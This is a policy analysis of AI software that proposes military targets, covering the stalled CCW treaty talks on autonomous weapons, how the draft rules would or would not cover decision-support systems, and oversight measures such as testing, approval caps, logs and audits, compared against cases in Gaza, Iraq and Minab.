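A buyer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose four companies could do the job, and each had a 50% chance of refusing a particular term. All four would refuse only about 6% of the time if they decided independently, but 50% of the time if they always made the same choice. A single company's refusal therefore matters mostly through its effect on the others.

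The evidence on that effect is mixed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Smaller firms also stood to gain. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) found that generals and investors had begun calling defence AI start-ups.

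A supplier's refusal can cause delay, as one member of the Maven team said Google's did. Anthropic did not try to delay the Pentagon. Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until a replacement was ready, so that troops would not lose a tool in the middle of a war. That was reasonable if the tool protected people, but it meant that the dispute did not interrupt targeting.

Nobody outside the military can say whether civilians near a target are safer with Grok or ChatGPT in Maven than they were with Claude. Michael compared the models' speed and popularity, and the Pentagon has published no error rates for any of them. A company may reasonably refuse a task to avoid sharing responsibility for the results, even if a competitor will accept it the next day. But protecting civilians would require the same restriction on every supplier, which a law or treaty could impose and contracts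 with individual companies cannot.

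## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could apply the same restriction to every armed force that joined it, and to their suppliers. Governments have come closest to negotiating one on military AI in a series of talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These talks concern autonomous weapons, which attack without further human intervention. People approved the attacks in Gaza, in Maven's early strikes and at Minab, so new rules would cover similar attacks only if they also applied to software that proposes targets for people to approve.

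### Thirteen years under a consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980. It consists of a general agreement and five protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they met informally in each of the next three years and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this was far from negotiating an outcome. The group met for ten days a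 year and worked from a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later there were 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, 55% of its membership.

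The group adopted its final report in September 2026, but only after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer mentioned the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

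### The outcome in November 2026

The parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty and writes for Lex International, which campaigns for humanitarian law. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

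The supporters gave up more and more of their proposal in closed meetings. By Friday night, the word "protocol" had been replaced by an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by half past three.

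The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can therefore still block a binding text at that point.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The step is small: the mandate used to cover elements of an instrument and now covers the instrument itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promote the laws of war, regretted that the parties had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Al-Monitor (2026), In den Bosch had already told reporters in March that states would miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline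 for a treaty.

### The arguments for and against a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Seventy-six states were willing to negotiate from the draft. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure, partly because it counts support for a treaty in general. Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

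The governments explained their reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. New Zealand wanted common standards that would last. Mexico said technology was moving fast and the law had to keep up.

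Russia replied that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and at the November conference it favoured voluntary norms. India warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research. Türkiye said the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

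These arguments are legal and technical, but *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) suggests a simpler motive, that great powers want to avoid limits on a technology in which they are competing. That would explain why Russia objected to a single verb. It does not refute the argument that existing law is enough, because a state can make that argument both sincerely and for its own advantage.

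Singapore made a more practical objection. It shares the hope for binding rules but doubts that a treaty would work if the states most able to build the weapons stayed out. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines partly supports this doubt. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. More than 160 states did, although several European members have recently withdrawn because they feel threatened by Russia.

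Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere, but some supporters of a treaty disagree. South Africa wants negotiations but warned that moving them would deepen divisions. Panama suggested staying inside the convention and using Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on additional protocols. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one, though they might still face a demand for consensus once it met.

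### Applying the draft to software that proposes targets

*Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December 2025 for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), shows what states were discussing before the last round of cuts. Under its definition, such a system joins at least one weapon with "technological components" into a working whole that "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those tasks.

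Suppose an army's software ranks buildings for attack. An officer looks at each proposal for 20 seconds and approves it, and an aircrew drops the bomb. This system falls outside the definition for two reasons. First, the software identifies buildings and helps to select them, but people carry out the attack. Second, the officer intervenes before each strike, and the draft sets no minimum for how long or how carefully an operator must consider a target.

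The drafters did close one loophole by specifying that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the target's parameters in advance, for example by telling it to attack any rocket launcher in a valley. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair added this when he restored the word "identify" to the definition, because some delegations feared that the extra verb would narrow it. The draft has no similar provision for an operator who approves every target without really checking. A lawyer could argue that a reflexive click is not an intervention, but the draft gives no test for distinguishing such a click from a real intervention.

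The word "can" extends the definition a little, so a weapon able to complete an attack alone would probably be covered even if its crew normally approved each target. If engineers connected the ranking software directly to armed drones that could fire without approval, the software would become one of the "technological components" and the whole combination would be covered. If the drones could not fire until somebody pressed a button, the same software with the same errors would again be outside the rules.

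The table applies the main provisions of the December draft to the army's software.

| Provision | Does it apply to the software? | What it would add if it did |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of war govern every means and method of warfare, whatever the technology | Yes | Nothing, since this is already the law |
| No use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires | No | Little, since the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks |
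| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | No | A reason to cap the number of proposals an officer handles |
| Realistic testing, training, and measures against bias and automation bias | No | Tests of whether officers catch wrong proposals in 20 seconds |
| Understandable displays and clear instructions for users | No | A display that shows the age and source of each record |
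| Internal investigation of incidents that may have broken the law | No | Inquiries that examine what the software recommended |

The provision on automation bias fits the officer better than most users of autonomous weapons, because the officer's whole job is to check the software's output. Nobody reviews an autonomous weapon's individual targets, so the bias can affect only decisions such as whether to launch the weapon or call it back.

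The draft's statement that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" also applies only to decisions about autonomous weapons. This limit matters little, because ordinary law already holds people and states responsible for their attacks. The practical measures matter more, but most are worded with "should" rather than "must", so even a binding version of the draft might leave armies free to ignore them.

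The text that states adopted in September 2026 is weaker in several places. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed provisions that the group had to keep, including the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and a requirement for traceability. After the text was adopted, Brazil said that it fell short on the ban and no longer required traceability. The requirement for human involvement became "control and human judgment", which Italy said people may exercise directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control.

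The ICRC also wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would reliably spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. An object that is a lawful target only because of its use can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers.

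The school building at Minab had changed in much the same way, having once been part of a naval base. The ICRC's reasoning therefore applies to a database used to propose buildings as targets as well as to a weapon that attacks them. But both additions cover only autonomous weapons, and the working paper does not mention decision-support systems.

### The instruments that cover decision support

According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, governments until recently discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons. Since 2023 they have also discussed its wider uses, in separate forums. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. It also asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those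 uses include decision support. A successor resolution in 2025 provided for more informal discussion. The General Assembly has kept autonomous weapons in separate resolutions, such as 80/57.

A group of states led by the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, which the State Department said covered decision-support systems as well as weapons. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced other declarations. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that the blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul proposed measures including "appropriate safeguards to reduce the risk of malfunctions or unintended consequences". This wording would cover the army's ranking software, but it does not specify which safeguards are appropriate.

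Support for these declarations has fallen. More than 60 countries signed the Seoul blueprint, including the United States but not China. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed at the next summit, in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China signed.

The ICRC has separately advised governments that decision-support tools should support human decision-makers and not replace them. The ordinary laws of war are the only binding rules that apply to software that proposes targets.

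| Instrument | Covers software that proposes targets? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws of war | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it | Yes |
| Elements that the CCW group adopted in September 2026 | Only where they restate existing law | No |
| Instrument due from the CCW group by the end of 2028 | Unlikely, given its mandate | Undecided |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 and its successor | Yes, as part of military AI | No |
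| 2023 declaration and REAIM documents | Yes, as part of military AI | No |
| ICRC recommendations | Yes, in its separate advice | No |

### Whether decision support needs a new rule

There is a good case that existing law is sufficient for decision support. An officer has to verify a target and weigh the harm to civilians whether the information came from software, an informant or a paper map. The ordinary duty to take precautions would have protected the school at Minab if the planners had checked the building properly. With decision support, a person has also always approved the attack, whereas the worry about autonomous weapons is that no one may have done so.

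A new rule would also be difficult to draft. Software that translates intercepted calls or sorts satellite photographs can influence the choice of a target. A definition broad enough to cover Maven might cover all of these tools, including ones that help spare civilians. Suppliers would be tempted to relabel their products to avoid a narrow definition. After more than a decade of talks, states were still arguing in the last week about the definition of an autonomous weapon. Adding a second disputed category would have given opponents of a treaty another reason to delay.

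But the argument from existing law does not fully support its proponents' conclusion. The duty to take "feasible" precautions does not specify how an army should test its software, how many proposals one officer can review or what records to keep. The drafters thought autonomous weapons needed guidance on testing, training and investigations even though existing law already applies to them. Their reasons apply equally to an officer who has 20 seconds to review each building proposed as a target.

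A rule that applies only to autonomous weapons is also easy for armies to avoid. An army that finds the duties burdensome can add an approval button and assign one tired operator to it. Civilians would gain little from this, and the weapon would no longer be subject to the rules on testing and automation bias. No published data show how many AI-assisted strikes a person approves, but armed forces describe human approval as their normal practice, and the accounts of strikes in Gaza, of Maven's early use and of Minab describe people deciding to attack. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave most current AI-assisted strikes unchanged.

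Some people in Geneva have noticed the problem. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a September side event on "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its programme. A year earlier, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) warned in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states might be missing a chance to align the weapons talks with the wider talks on military AI.

States could avoid much of the difficulty over definitions by attaching duties to the decision to attack rather than to a type of software. Anyone approving a strike would then have to check it to the same standard, whether they used Maven or a paper map. The expert group cannot easily take this up, because its mandate for 2027 and 2028 covers only lethal autonomous weapons, and widening it would require the agreement of all 128 parties.

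## Oversight measures tested against the four targeting cases

A duty to check every target before striking it means little unless rules specify who does the checking, what evidence they need and who can stop the strike. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed measures that would specify these details. No published trial seems to have tested any of them in wartime targeting, so what they would have changed in Gaza, Somalia, Iraq or Minab can only be inferred.

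### Legal review and local testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine, before it adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether using it would break international law. Military lawyers usually conduct these reviews. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy. A program that ranks buildings for attack could go unreviewed because it is not obviously a weapon, although a government could treat it as a means or method of warfare.

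Frequent updates also complicate legal review. Hegseth wants troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, so lawyers who spend a month reviewing one version may finish just as the next arrives. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Adam Schiff (the HALO Act), would have the Pentagon monitor each system continuously and identify changes in its design or surroundings that call for a new test or legal review. Lawyers could then ignore changes such as a new menu layout and concentrate on those that affect who gets attacked.

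Some of those changes can be made without a software update. The lower threshold and broader definition of a Hamas member that officers described for Lavender needed no new code. If a lawyer's approval had specified both, officers would have had to go back to the lawyer before changing either. But the review would be a formality if lawyers saw only the developer's description and never an error rate.

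Error rates depend on local conditions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A unit deploying to a snowy region needs to know the accuracy in snow, which an average would hide. Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would require evidence that a system errs no more often than trained operators before the defence secretary could waive the bill's ban on certain autonomous weapons, but that comparison doesn't account for the number of targets the software proposes.

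Testing Lavender need not have taken much work. Twenty analysts could have checked 400 randomly chosen names in a 40-hour week, spending two hours on each. If they had found 40 mistakes, the true error rate would probably have been between 7% and 13%. Testers from outside the unit, applying the legal definition of a fighter, might have found a much higher error rate than the army's own reported check did.

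In the United States, the Pentagon's operational testing office would do most of this work under a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Checks on each target

A targeting display can show the age and source of each record. The HALO Act would require systems to show operators the quality and sufficiency of the data behind an output in real or near-real time. At Minab, a label with the record's age might have shown that it predated the wall between the school and the base. But commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence, so they might have ignored a label too.

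A hold would be harder to ignore, because the target could not reach the strike unit until a named officer had attached recent evidence. If 150 of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran had old records, and each took two hours to recheck, fifty analysts could have rechecked them all in a single shift. The display would have to show the date of the underlying image, since an analyst could otherwise make a ten-year-old record look new by opening and saving it. In Gaza, a hold might have saved the two women killed in the strike on a money changer who was not there.

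Armed forces also keep lists of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools. Targeting software could check these lists along with the public maps that some experts suggested after Minab. The main difficulty is keeping the lists current. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a test that the software would fail if it recommended a strike where a red cross, red crescent or red crystal was present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to certify that testing had taken account of local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

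A map check would probably have flagged the Minab school, but an emblem test probably would not, since schools do not normally carry the emblems it looks for. Neither would have helped the Malaka family in Gaza City, because ordinary homes are not on protected-site lists. Commanders can also override a list. American forces bombed a dam in Syria that was on their no-strike list, according to a New York Times investigation cited in a Crisis Group report.

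Reviewers need time to use any of this information. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to Congress, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to urgent defences. Five seconds might help an operator stop a drone that is about to fire, but it is far too short for reviewing a list of names. B., the Israeli officer who described Lavender, reported spending 20 seconds on each name.

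A cap on approvals would work better for lists. At 20 seconds a name, one officer can approve 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift. At half an hour each, the same officer can approve 16, so a force that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day needs 63 reviewers. A commander who will not assign that many has to strike fewer targets.

A reviewer can still wait out the half-hour without reading anything. Commanders could detect this by planting false proposals in the queue, much as airport security services project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 false proposals at 16 files a shift but only 15 of 50 at 100 files, commanders would know roughly where to set the cap. The system would have to delete every false proposal automatically before it could reach a pilot.

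### Logs and independent audit

The HALO Act would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for a review after the strike. But as Just Security points out, the Senate bills give little guidance on exactly what a force must keep. A useful log would include the scores, images and software versions that investigators would need in cases like Lavender and Maven, along with any warnings on the screen and anything the reviewer changed. Storage would cost little, since even at 50 megabytes per target, 1,000 targets a day would fill only 50 gigabytes.

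With such a log, CENTCOM could have told journalists whether AI helped select the car that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died beside. At Minab, the log would show who dismissed which warning, and officers who knew their decisions were being logged might have been slower to dismiss one.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan asks for records from operators, commanders and legal advisers that support independent review, "not just internal record keeping". In the United States, congressional auditors or the Pentagon's inspector general could review these records, since both have staff with security clearances.

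Auditors could read a random sample of the targeting files instead of all of them. The United States and Israel struck about 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, according to an Airwars figure that Just Security quotes. If 1% of the files contained the same fault, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Fifteen auditors who each read one file a day would finish in 20 working days. The auditors would have to draw the sample themselves, because a unit that picks its own can leave out the worst strikes.

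### A civilian-harm office, publication and payments

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme was meant to work before a strike as well as after. ProPublica describes a plan to embed prevention specialists within targeting teams. The department had hired more than 160 people for civilian-harm work by the end of 2024, according to research cited by Just Security. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $32 million a year, about 0.003% of the $1.141 trillion in the 2027 defence bill.

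Such specialists could have questioned Israel's assumption that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector, or asked whether a building beside an Iranian base was still military. They are also the obvious people to investigate deaths afterwards. But the office becomes a formality if its staff only receive targets that commanders have already approved, or if the law requires the office but nobody funds it, as has been the case in the United States since 2025.

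Publishing investigations lets other people correct them. According to a Just Security article, the Pentagon's inspector general refused to release the report on the 2021 Kabul strike because it was classified. The Minab report is still unpublished. A law could require an unclassified summary within, say, 90 days, stating how old the data was, whether software proposed the target and what warnings appeared. Lawyers would have to remove secret sources, but the bigger drawback is embarrassment. The Just Security article proposes that Congress make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms are implicated in civilian harm, even if they only supported a human decision.

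Compensation payments help victims but do little to prevent strikes. At a hypothetical $20,000 per death, compensating the families of the 156 people killed in Minab would cost about $3.1 million, roughly the price of one or two Tomahawk missiles. Because payment depends on recording a death, a compensation scheme would at least improve the count of the dead. It could also become a cheap way to close a case without explaining the strike.

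### Which failures each measure would catch

The judgements in the table are inferences from published accounts of the four cases, and none of them appears in the sources named here. "Strong" means that the measure, if properly run, would probably have stopped or exposed that kind of failure.

| Measure | Identification | Weighing | Checking | Counting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review, repeated after major changes | Partial: could have stopped officers lowering Lavender's threshold on their own | Weak: a casualty allowance is an order, not a weapon | Weak: lawyers approve the tool, not each target | None: the review precedes any strike |
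| Testing in local conditions | Strong: would have shown how many civilians Lavender flagged | Partial: could have tested Israel's estimates on buildings with known occupants | Weak: an accurate model can still repeat an old record | None: a test records no wartime deaths |
| Age and source labels, with a hold | Partial: shows that a name came from a score, but not whether it is right | Partial: exposes old phone data behind an estimate | Strong: would have held the Minab school's record | Weak: helps only if investigators receive the labels |
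| Protected-site check | Partial: finds schools, but not misidentified people | Weak: a list does not show who is in a house | Strong: the Minab school had a public website | None: the check ends before the strike |
| Cap on approvals, with planted errors | Partial: extra time helps only if there is evidence to consult | Weak: a careful officer can still use the full allowance | Strong: shows the pace at which reviewers start missing errors | None: it measures reviewers, not deaths |
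| Logs | Partial: reveal repeated errors, but only after the first strikes | Partial: preserve estimates for comparison with real tolls | Partial: make it riskier to dismiss a warning | Strong: would show whether AI had a part in al-Rawi's death |
| Independent audit | Strong: outsiders could apply the legal definition of a fighter | Partial: can expose bad estimates, but not change the limit | Partial: finds hasty approvals after the event | Partial: auditors can compare files with outside reports of deaths |
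| Staffed civilian-harm office | Partial: can challenge doubtful listings | Partial: can improve estimates, but commanders set the limit | Partial: specialists may spot a school if commanders listen | Strong: somebody has the job of investigating reports |
| Publication of investigations | Weak: corrects only later lists | Partial: opens the allowances to public criticism | Partial: warns other units about a faulty database | Strong: outsiders can challenge an official count |
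| Payments to victims | None: the force must already accept that the victim was a civilian | Weak: small payments hardly change a commander's decision | None: payment comes too late | Partial: creates a record, but only of accepted claims |

No measure strongly affects how civilian deaths are weighed. Better information would have raised some of the Israeli estimates, but it would not have lowered the allowance of 20 civilian deaths. Only a commander or a government can lower that number, and these measures can at most show the resulting harm.

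### Secrecy, speed and opponents

Armed forces object that scrutiny would reveal secrets. This is a serious objection to publishing raw logs, which could identify an informant or show what a satellite can detect. It is a weak objection to tests, holds, caps or internal logs, because none of them requires publishing anything. Auditors with clearances can also work in secret. At present, secrecy keeps out even the people responsible for oversight. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that both the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat said Congress lacked a detailed enough view of the military's use of AI in the Iran war.

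The objection about speed has more merit. ARI, which supports limits, accepts that observing and deciding faster gives a side an advantage. A two-hour check on a launcher that is about to fire could lead to deaths. The Minab strike, however, was not urgent in this way. A protected-site check takes seconds in either case. Holds and caps could exempt targets where delay would endanger people, provided the log records each exemption. If 900 of 1,000 targets were exempt, auditors would know the rule had become a formality.

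Some officers also fear that rules will outlast their usefulness. The retired general Bill Bender, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, supports oversight but expects restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improves. Regular tests would partly address his concern, since a commander could raise a cap once reviewers were catching planted errors at a faster pace.

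Opponents could also exploit the checks. They might paint a red cross on an ammunition store or put launchers beside a school. If a protected-site check triggers a human review rather than an automatic ban, the force can still attack such a place if the law allows it. Opponents could use a published minimum review time to work out how long they had to move, so a force could give the figure only to its auditors.

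In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, another retired general, doubts that a system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an equal such as China. The pace and scale of such a war would overwhelm specialists who study each building, which is a reason to add automatic checks rather than rely on an office alone.

### Proposals before Congress

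Senators introduced several military AI bills in May and June 2026, and Just Security compares six of them. The HALO Act, which went to committee on 8 June, is among the most detailed. It would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. The bill also refers to the Pentagon's ethical principles and its 2022 implementation pathway as they stood on 1 January 2025, so Hegseth could not weaken the legal duty by rewriting them. But it covers AI that recommends targets only when that AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon could argue that a separate display like Maven is not part of one.

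The annual defence authorisation bill has a better chance of becoming law. The Senate committee's draft would require records of how autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting select targets, a repository of failures and near misses, realistic testing, and training in how to override a system's output. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft defines that responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". An officer who approves names in 20 seconds meets this part of the definition even if he never intervenes.

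The House version would come closer to filling the gap in Directive 3000.09 by requiring the Pentagon to extend the directive to systems that support or recommend decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". But the Pentagon would still write the rules and could again use a phrase as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

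According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills addresses the pace of strikes or requires reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. The bills would therefore do the most to improve records and testing, and the least to help overworked reviewers or families trying to learn why a relative died.

These gaps came up again in the autumn. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) took evidence on decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting. The commission, a bipartisan House body, cannot pass legislation, and none of its five listed witnesses was a serving Pentagon official. Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* reported witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. On 2 November, *Questions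 for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Congress, unlike journalists, can compel officials to answer.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The AI clauses come from the summer drafts. None is law yet, and negotiators can change or drop them.

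### European proposals

European law leaves much of this subject to national governments. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Fund, which pays for weapons research, may not finance lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. It can still finance software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. All EU members have ratified Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons. They could agree to review targeting software in the same way.

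*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the Centre for European Policy, argues that the main failure lies in the institutions around the software. Officers can formally reject a target, but incentives, automation bias and opaque systems make them unlikely to do so. Some opponents of regulation say that nobody can regulate a technology well until its effects are clear, by which time it is too entrenched to change. Küsters and Conradie reply that researchers had described these failures years before the systems went into use. Their claim that it is increasingly certain that Claude identified the Minab school is weaker, because no public evidence establishes that it did.

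They also concede that limits adopted only by Western states would burden those states without producing the wider humanitarian benefits that might justify the burden. They therefore want international commitments that other countries can verify. Such commitments matter more for a cap that slows a whole campaign than for a map check, which takes almost no effort even if an enemy refuses to run one.

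Secret evidence is difficult to verify, but partial verification may be possible. A force could publish a short code each day, computed from its targeting logs, that reveals nothing about the targets. If a court or an inspector later obtained the logs, they could recompute the code to check whether anyone had altered the logs since the code was published. This check would not detect strikes that the force never logged, so inspectors would still have to compare the logs with outside records of where the bombs fell.
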